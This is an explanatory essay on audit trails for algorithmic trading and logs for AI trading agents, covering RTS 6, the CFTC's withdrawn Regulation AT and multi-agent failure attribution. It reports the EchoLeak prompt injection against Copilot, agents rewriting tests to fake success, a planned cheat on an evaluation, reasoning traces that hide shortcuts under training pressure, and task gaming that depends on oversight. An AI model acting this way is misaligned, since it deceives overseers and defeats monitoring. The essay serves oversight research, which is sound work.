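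These records say more about what changed than why. An entry might read "cancellation distance raised from 0 to 50 units", and both a cautious market maker and a spoofer could have made that change. The tests have a similar limitation. One of their aims is to ensure that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, but a spoofing program that works perfectly does exactly what its owner intended. (RTS 6 separately requires firms to monitor their own trading for manipulation.)

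Small changes may also escape the rules. ESMA warns that minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a program raises a setting by 1% each trading day, the setting doubles in 70 trading days, although no single adjustment looks important.

In August 2025, the FCA published a review of how well trading firms that use their own money were following RTS 6. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that many firms kept good inventories of their algorithms, listing each one's objective, owner, markets and risk settings. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, others had sparse lists that did not identify the responsible operators or were updated slowly.

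Of these records, the "objective" entry comes closest to a statement of intent. A spoofer would not disclose spoofing there, but a false entry can still be useful. If the inventory describes a program as a market maker but the program never posts new quotes after cancelling, the firm will have to explain the discrepancy.

### Regulation AT

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have given it access to the code itself. Covered firms would have had to keep a "source code repository" with copies of all the code they used in live trading, and to record each material change, including who made it, when, and its coding purpose. The agency could have inspected the code and these records under its ordinary record-keeping rule, without a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can contest.

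The agency wanted to be able to investigate market disruptions and failures of price discovery. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, called the code provisions the most important part of the proposal. It argued that without them regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone".

Most of the industry disagreed. The agency received 54 comment letters on the whole proposal, held a public roundtable in June 2016 and received 19 more. Many commenters feared that the government would collect everyone's code and store it centrally. A revised proposal from the CFTC (2016) replied that it had never intended to do this, and made several changes:

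- The agency could obtain code only through a subpoena or a "special call", a demand from its market oversight division. The commissioners themselves would have to approve either one.
- Firms would keep their source code, records of changes to it and log files of their systems' activity for five years.
- "Source code" would include configuration files and parameters, and logic built into computer chips.
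- A test based on trading volume would limit the rule to about 120 firms. Some commenters had estimated that the original could force thousands to register.

The agency added log files because several commenters and roundtable participants had said that code alone would not explain a trading problem. Logs could help show whether market data, a changed setting or a component of the code had triggered the behaviour. But firms would have had to keep only the logs they already produced in the ordinary course of business, however few those were. The same condition applied to records of changes. The revised description of these records still included who made each change and when, but it no longer mentioned the purpose, which would have made intent harder to prove.

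The commissioners voted to issue the revision on 4 November 2016, with J. Christopher Giancarlo dissenting. The revision drew 27 more letters, and the commission never adopted it. Giancarlo chaired the CFTC from 2017 to 2019. In June 2020, under his successor, the commission withdrew both versions.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020) cites the comments and "further consideration" as reasons for withdrawing the proposed rules. Commenters had objected that the rules were too prescriptive, duplicated existing risk controls and cost more than they were worth. The agency also noted that it had based the proposals on assumptions about how risky automated trading was compared with other electronic trading. It rejected three policies outright: registering more types of trading firm, setting detailed requirements for risk controls, and compelling firms to hand over source code without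 a subpoena.

### The case for and against access

Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, accepted that regulators sometimes need to see code, but pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain it by subpoena. His main objection was that the code's owner would have no say. The recipient of a subpoena can challenge its scope and timing, or claim that some of the material is legally privileged, but a special call under the rule offered no such opportunity. He thought that this denied owners due process, and that a court might find the rule unconstitutional, since the US Constitution also protects people against unreasonable searches.

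The CFTC replied that Congress had already required registered firms to keep their books and records open to its staff. It wanted to use the special call for market oversight, and typically used subpoenas to investigate suspected offences. Giancarlo answered that the special call would be no faster than a subpoena because both needed a vote of the commissioners. He added that the rule would not stop oversight staff from passing code to enforcement staff, who could then obtain it without a subpoena.

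After an event like the 2014 Treasury episode, a regulator may want the code of ten firms without suspecting any of them, and a tool designed for enforcement is poorly suited to that. But the CFTC never explained why the code's owner should lose the right to object. A special call that firms could contest in court would have addressed most of Giancarlo's complaint, though it would have caused some delay.

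Firms also worried about theft. A profitable trading program can be a firm's most valuable asset, and a rival who obtained the code could copy it or trade against it. The CFTC pointed to laws that prohibit its staff from disclosing trade secrets, but those laws do little to stop hackers. Giancarlo noted that intruders had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency. A former employee of a banking regulator had also copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives, which he could not find when the agency asked for them back.

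Giancarlo suggested the rule could require the CFTC to inspect code at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC said it could use on-site inspection or offline computers, but did not commit to either in the rule. Giancarlo's criticism was reasonable and fairly easy to address. However, it is a weak argument for subpoenas, because a thief can steal subpoenaed code from the same servers.

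Giancarlo also feared that other governments would copy the rule. The United States had opposed Chinese demands to see American technology firms' code, and he thought Regulation AT would make that position hard to defend. The risk seems real but limited, since US agencies could already obtain code by subpoena and the new precedent would have been about procedure.

Many trading firms use software from outside vendors without having seen its code, and vendors said they would not show it to the firms. The revised rule would have let a firm rely on a certificate from the vendor if the firm checked its accuracy. Giancarlo called this unworkable because the firm would need a new certificate after every material change and might not have the expertise to check it.

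Some commenters doubted that the CFTC's staff could understand the code. The Knight Capital case suggests that regulators sometimes can, since the SEC traced the fault through years of changes to the firm's software.

Keeping code was less disputed than who could see it. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, opposed a "repository" but supported a duty to preserve code and track material changes. A subpoena can obtain only the versions a firm still has, but the CFTC dropped this duty along with the disputed access rules when it withdrew the proposal.

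### Whether source code would settle the matter

Supporters and opponents of Regulation AT both treated source code as the key to a trading strategy. For a conventional program, the code gives an investigator the decision logic, which is π in the earlier formula a = π(x, h). She still needs h, the hidden part of the program's state.

Suppose that the program in the 10:40 example has a rule that withdraws the offer if fewer than N units are ahead of it in the queue. The program reads N from a configuration file each morning, so the same source code can produce different behavior. If N is 0, the condition is never met, and the offer of 500 is a genuine one that stays in the book until someone buys it or another rule removes it. If N is 50, the program withdraws the offer just as buyers get close to it, so it will rarely fill.

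The CFTC's broad definition of source code would have covered the setting N, but the agency still had to ask firms whether they stored such settings in their code or in their log files. An investigator also needs its value at 10:40 rather than at the end of the day, because a trader may be able to change it in a second.

If the investigator has the right version of the code, the settings and the inputs in the sequence they arrived, she can run the program again. She should first check that it reproduces the recorded orders. She can then change one input at a time to see what the program would have done if, for example, buyers had approached the large offer before the small bid filled. For this purpose, code is far better than any number of order records, because she does not have to wait for the situation to arise.

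RTS 6 requires a firm's surveillance system to be able to replay the firm's orders and transactions after the event. This is much weaker than being able to run the program, because a replay can't show what the program would have done in other circumstances.

Programs that learn are harder to examine because their strategies are in the numbers they learned, not in the code that trained them. A person can read the few hundred numbers in Byrd's program, but not the millions in a large neural network. An investigator with a saved copy of the network can still run it on invented situations and see what it does. Trading Technologies, a software vendor, argued in the debate over Regulation AT that tests should focus on a program's output, not its source code.

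Anyone examining an order needs a copy of the program as it was when it placed that order. If the program keeps learning as it trades, the parameters that produced an order at 10:40 may no longer exist by noon. ESMA suggests that firms consider testing again after they retrain a program, but a program that learns continuously has no obvious point at which one version ends and the next begins.

Running a trading algorithm does not reveal why someone wanted it. Even if an investigator knows that the setting N was 50, they still need messages or testimony to learn why someone chose that value.

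Code can help show what caused a price move, but an investigator often needs code from traders who aren't suspected of anything. In the three-seller example, she would need C's code to find out whether C was copying A. After a real crash, she might need code from dozens of firms, along with the state of each program at the time. Even then, she would have to guess what the human traders would have done.

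### What regulators can demand in 2026

Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, allows a national regulator to require a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies, the parameters and limits that apply to them, and details of how the firm tested them. The regulator can also request more information about the algorithms and the systems that run them at any time. The article does not mention source code, and a firm might argue that a good description is enough. RTS 6 adds that regulators must be able to reach the staff who monitor the algorithms in real time, so they can ask questions during trading.

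ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 explains how supervisors should apply these rules. It states that a firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others, and that its contracts must give it enough information to show that it complies. RTS 6 requires a firm to ensure that its compliance staff have a general understanding of how its algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This is a broad reading of a rule that does not mention AI, and ESMA does not specify what would count as an adequate explanation. The EU's AI Act adds little for now, because it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

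Changes to UK transaction reporting will reduce the number of fields in a report from 65 to 52, according to the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026). The identifiers for algorithms will remain, and the conditions for reporting them will not change.

In the United States, after the 2020 withdrawal, the CFTC still had to use a subpoena to compel a firm to hand over source code. Under Rule 8210, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, can require its members to testify and to supply information and records, but the rule does not cover trading firms that are not members.

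An EU investigator can expect to find a code name for the algorithm, a history of changes and a person to question. A CFTC investigator can compel a firm to produce its code if the firm still has it. Neither can count on finding the market data and forecasts the program was using when it acted. RTS 6 requires records of orders, trades and software changes but not of these inputs, and the American proposal would have required firms to keep input logs only if they already made them.

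## What logs of AI agents should record

Suppose the pension fund hands its trading in Halden to an AI agent built on a large language model. The agent reads news, market data and messages from the fund's managers, and sends orders through software tools. At 14:07 it sells 60,000 shares in one order, and the price drops from 20.00 to 18.40.

A log of the agent's external actions would contain this order, the web pages the agent opened and the e-mails it sent. Such a log has the same gaps as an order record. The list of actions could be the same whether the agent relied on a wrong figure, misunderstood its instructions or carried out a manager's plan to push the price down.

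In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this problem arises when a team of AI agents fails at a task. They examined 184 logs, collected by other researchers, that contained what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably work out from the log which agent went wrong and when. A list of external actions would contain even less, because it would omit the agents' messages to one another.

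The algorithm state of an agent like the fund's is easier to record than that of most trading programs, because most of it is text that a firm can save. A language model bases each response on the text it is given, including its instructions, the results its tools returned and its own earlier writing. Some of the state may be elsewhere, since the model's supplier can add its own instructions and a tool can keep settings from an earlier session. The decision logic is in the model's billions of learned numbers, which the supplier can save but nobody can read like source code.

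### Three types of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent's failures into three types:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every use) and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input and passes its requests to tools.
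- Contextual factors come from the particular occasion, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws in observable behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal the recipient's private data. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to block the instructions or the outgoing data, and the contextual factor was a malicious e-mail in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is less clear. The model may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's requests, or it may have recognised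 them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The leak would look the same to an outsider in both cases, but the two errors probably need different remedies.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of information to test such explanations. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. System documentation and access include the model's version and settings, the history of changes, and the means to run the model again. Information about tools covers what each tool does, what state it was in and which errors it returned. A user's prompt mainly helps investigators identify contextual factors, and a change log helps them identify system factors. To identify cognitive errors, they rely mostly on what the model wrote and did, and on running it again.

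Even a developer with all these records may not find the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. The company had complete access to the system but could only hypothesize that several changes, which had looked beneficial individually, "may have played a part" when combined. To confirm this, it would have needed to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes.

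### The records of one damaging trade

At 13:50 on the day of the Halden sale, the fund held 100,000 shares, and a manager told the agent to cut the holding to 40,000 by the close without moving the price much. Before selling, the agent asked a market data tool how many shares buyers were bidding for within five cents of the best price. The tool returned 71,000, but the true figure was 7,100. A good log would contain the following fields.

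| Field | Entry for the Halden sale | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, including blocked attempts | One order to sell 60,000 shares at the best available prices | What happened | Why it happened |
| Instructions | The manager's message and the fund's standing rules | Intent of the people in charge | Aims that nobody wrote down |
| Full input | All the text in front of the model at 14:07 | State | Which parts of the text mattered |
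| Tool responses | "71,000 shares" | State | Whether the figure was right |
| Model version and settings | The exact version and how much randomness it used | Logic, because an investigator can run the model again | How the model's numbers produce its choices |
| Reasoning trace | "There are enough bids to sell everything now" | Logic, and sometimes intent | Whether this was the real reason |
| Permissions | Orders of up to 100,000 shares without approval, a limit that the manager had raised from 5,000 in May | Cause of the order, and who was responsible | Why the manager raised the limit |

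An investigator can still use the audit trail to rebuild the order book at 14:07 and find bids for only 7,100 shares. Only the agent's log shows that the tool gave the agent a different number, so the investigator needs both records to conclude that the tool was wrong.

She can then run the agent again with the correct figure. Suppose it sells everything at once in 60 of 100 runs with the wrong figure and in 3 of 100 with the correct one. If the wrong figure never prevents such a sale, the probability that the error was a but-for cause of this sale is 57/60, or 95%. The permissions show that the changed limit was another but-for cause, because under the old limit the order would have waited for someone's approval.

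These tests examine what caused the order. They don't show how far the price would have fallen without it, because that depends on the other traders, whose programs are not in the fund's log.

The log might also not show what the manager intended. Suppose the agent had twice before sold a large holding in one order and made the price drop. If the manager had read the logs of both sales and wanted the price to fall again, he could write an instruction that looked innocent and expect the same result. The investigator would need to know who had read the earlier logs and whether the fund stood to gain from a lower price.

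The agent should not be able to alter its own log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents changed the code testing them so that it would report success. Chen and colleagues used a separate program that sat between the agents and their models and copied every request and response. A trading firm could log its agents in much the same way.

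### What analysts have learned from fuller logs

Most tests of AI agents record only whether the agent passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs behind one such test, τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and has to follow the airline's written policy. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent would complete on all five attempts. The 13 models in the study averaged 20.8%.

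From the scores, the agents looked very unreliable. However, the logs showed that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the last eight had errors in the database or the grading. On the remaining 25 tasks the average score was 40.0%, which implies that the agents scored under 2% on the faulty ones. As with Knight Capital's test data in 2011, the outcomes pointed to bad decisions when much of the fault lay in what the programs had to work with. (Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they may have missed faulty tasks that agents passed for the wrong reasons.)

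The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed for a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy did not allow. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had roughly the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

A log may need to include inputs that nobody meant to give the agent. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. A log that omitted error messages as technical clutter would not have shown this.

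Finding the relevant passage in a long log is also difficult. Dubois and colleagues investigated why agents did unexpectedly badly on a set of computer security puzzles. When they read some of the logs, they found agents refusing to take key steps, often because the steps were "too dangerous". They then searched all the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because the models phrased them in many different ways. Another language model can read the logs and label what it finds, though Kirgis and colleagues advise checking its labels against human ones.

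They also warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment. If agents that repeat a search ten times fail more often than others, the repetition may be wasting their time, or they may be repeating searches because the task is hard. An investigator who finds that an agent's worst trades all followed long reasoning traces would have the same problem.

### Whether a reasoning trace gives the real reason

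The reasoning trace is the only field in the Halden log that resembles an explanation. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that planned in its trace to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. Without the trace, the skipped tests might have looked like a mistake.

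However, the model also learns to produce its reasoning trace, and training can change what the trace contains without improving what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, to estimate how such training affects a model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored only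 the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the change, although the run was small and Google did not use it for any model it released. At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

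An investigator can also use these figures to judge how strongly a clean trace suggests innocence. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent took a forbidden shortcut, and that an innocent agent would never mention one. If guilty agents leave the shortcut out of their reasoning 11.2% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the probability of guilt to 10%. If they leave it out 36.4% of the time, the probability falls only to 27%. The investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model to interpret the trace. A trace that contains a plan to cheat is strong evidence of guilt at either rate.

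Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that traces can be incomplete. A common test is to slip a hint about the answer into a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Dhoot tried this on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required some computation, probably because they needed to write the computation down. If so, a trace is more likely to omit the reason for a simple decision, such as selling now instead of later, than to omit a complicated scheme involving several accounts.

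An investigator can also test a suspected motive without relying on the trace. *Why do models task game* examines models that try to get credit for a task without properly doing it. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was and whether partial success would earn points, which is evidence that the behaviour was more than a crude habit. For the Halden sale, an investigator could change what the agent knows about who will review its trades, then see whether it still sells everything at once.

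### Why running the agent again may give a different result

These experiments require running the agent again, and it may act differently each time. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the fund's agent had a 3% chance of selling everything at once, an investigator who ran it ten times would have a 74% chance of never seeing that sale. An exact repeat is also less likely over a long task. If an agent makes 40 decisions in a row and has a 95% chance of repeating each one, it has a 13% chance of repeating them all.

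A firm can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, or by saving the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Even then, the results can differ because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. The servers that run large models process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The effect is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ.

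The agent's surroundings change too. By the next day Halden has a new price, the news site has a new front page and the supplier may have replaced the model. To come close to the original conditions, someone must have stored:

- the exact version of the model, and the software and type of hardware that ran it;
- the temperature, the seed and any other settings;
- the full input at each step, including the system prompt;
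- the scaffolding code;
- every tool response, in sequence.

With these records, the investigator can rerun the agent with the stored responses instead of live ones. This has the same weakness as replaying an order book without one trader's orders. If the agent requests Halden's average daily volume in the rerun but did not on the original day, the log contains no answer. The investigator then has to look up what the tool would have returned, or simulate the tool.

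Investigators often need to know only how likely the action was. With suitable access to the model, they can feed it the recorded input and calculate the probability of the recorded output without random sampling. They can then change the input and calculate the probability again. For studying a rare decision, this works better than running the agent repeatedly and hoping that the decision recurs.

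If the model belongs to an outside supplier, the fund probably cannot provide this access. Ezell and colleagues suggest that suppliers set up secure programmes for investigators, for example on their own premises. The supplier would also have to keep old versions of its models, because a version number is of little use if nobody can run that version.

### Finding the responsible agent in a team

The fund might use several agents, such as one that gathers data, one that checks risks and one that trades. Developers of such systems already try to work out which agent caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected the 184 logs that Chen and colleagues later examined. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

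The experts were looking for a "decisive error". An agent's action is a decisive error if the team failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If there are several, the earliest counts as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find these errors. They showed a model the whole log at once, showed it the log step by step, or repeatedly split the log in half and asked which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the error and 14.2% for naming the step.

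Chen and colleagues built a collection of 220 failures, each with the full input to every step, the tool responses and a description of the system. An AI agent searched each log for the error. By withholding some of the information and repeating the search on the same failures, the researchers could measure how much that information helped.

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
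|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full log, and the means to run the system again | 66.7% | 33.3% |

This is the most direct evidence that logs should include inputs as well as actions. Even with the full log, though, the search identified the wrong step more than two thirds of the time, and it also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full log fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. Rerunning the system helped less than one might hope.

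Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who were given 289 full logs disagreed in up to about 60% of cases about which steps had caused the failure. For example, one expert might think a team of agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper concludes that several answers can be right, and that language models do much better if the scoring allows for this. Newer methods, including those in *StepFinder* (2026) and *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), are still tested on the 184 logs from 2025, with a single correct answer for each.

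Which agent is responsible also depends on the rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose the fund's data agent reports bids for 71,000 shares instead of 7,100, the risk agent fails to check the number and the trading agent sells. Zhang and colleagues would hold the data agent responsible because it made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the risk agent, because the team could still have avoided the failure until that agent missed the mistake it was supposed to catch. The log is the same under both rules, so the fund has to decide what it expects of each agent.

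### Agents that belong to rival firms

The agents in these studies share a goal and take turns, so an analyst can say whether the team failed and what a correct action would have been. In a market, traders at rival firms have different goals and act at the same time. Some of them lose heavily in a price collapse while others profit, and a sale that contributes to the collapse need not be a mistake.

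The definition of a decisive error also gives odd results in a market. Under this definition, correcting one action also makes the later actions correct. Suppose A, B and C each sell 60 units, one after the other, in the market that collapses when sales exceed 100. If selling counts as the error, correcting A's sale also corrects the other two, so A gets all the blame because it sold first. But if B and C would have sold anyway, their 120 units would have made the price collapse without A.

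An investigator would still learn much more from all three firms' logs than from the order record. If C's trader is an AI agent, she could check whether its input included A's sale. If it did, she could remove the sale, run the agent again and find out whether it would still have sold. She needed to know this to tell whether C was copying A, and she could not learn it from the orders.

Doing this for a whole market would be much harder. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini on the day of the 2010 crash. If one agent behaves differently, the price changes, which changes the input to every other agent, so the investigator would have to run them all together in a simulated market. As with source code, she would need records from firms she does not suspect, and she could not run the human traders again. The comparison with a failed task is therefore fairly close for agents within one firm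 but weak for agents at competing firms.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The best-known logging rule for AI is Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Other articles require the companies that supply or use such systems to retain any logs they control for at least six months. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

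Neither date applies to the fund's agent, because the Act does not class algorithmic trading as high-risk. Article 12 would also be an incomplete model for a trading rule. For most systems, it describes what the logs are for and largely lets the supplier choose the fields, so it does not expressly require a reasoning trace or the full input.

The Act separately requires suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which would have suppliers describe the chain of events that led to an incident "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyse its root causes. A supplier that keeps fewer logs can reconstruct less. The log requirement in the CFTC's abandoned proposal had a similar weakness.

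For now, the records kept on a trading agent depend mainly on financial rules, such as the EU requirement to record material changes to trading software. A new sentence in a system prompt can alter an agent's behaviour as much as new code can, but it is unclear whether it counts as a material change. A sensible rule would treat prompts, permissions and model versions as part of the software.

The rule would also have to set a retention period. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the AI company Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. SEBI began examining Jane Street in April 2024, about three months after the trading of 17 January, and a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then. A six-month retention period would have given SEBI time to request the records, but it would have been too short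 for the US authorities who accused Sarao in 2015 of spoofing on the day of the 2010 crash.

### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Logs can contain clients' names, private messages and passwords, and keeping them for years increases the harm that a thief or a careless employee could do. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain only redacted logs, and that companies keep the full versions for investigators who request them. They also suggest keeping logs for a short time by default, and for longer when an agent does something risky, such as making financial decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise for trading, where a fund's instructions to its agent are usually less personal than a conversation with a chatbot. It would not work for customers whose contracts with an AI supplier rule out any storage, so a regulator might have to forbid such contracts for agents that trade.

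Storing an agent's inputs costs little if the firm saves only what is new at each step. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 200 tokens to its input. Saving the full input at every step would take about 100 million tokens, or roughly 400 megabytes of text, almost all of it repetition. Saving only the new text takes less than one megabyte, and the firm can still rebuild every input if it also records when the scaffolding deletes or summarises earlier text. Keeping old models in working order probably costs more, but a supplier can spread that cost across all its customers.

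Reading the logs is expensive too, especially if a language model has to read millions of tokens several times. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely is usually a better use of money than running extra tests. Someone investigating a damaging trade has an easier job than a researcher because the investigator already knows the time of the trade and the account involved.

Trading firms will object that prompts and reasoning traces reveal their strategies. This dispute is much like the one over source code, and the same safeguards would help. A reasoning trace may be even more sensitive than code, because a rival could understand it immediately. AI suppliers also have secrets, including system prompts and model parameters, so an investigator may have to make separate demands to the trading firm and its supplier to assemble one log.

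A firm may also prefer not to keep evidence that someone could use against it. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. If logging is voluntary, a firm that keeps good logs takes on a legal risk that its less careful rivals avoid. Requiring all firms to keep logs would remove that disadvantage, and the logs would sometimes protect the firms. In the 10:40 example, the honest dealer's orders were identical to the spoofer's, and a stored message from the client who backed out would have been his best defence.
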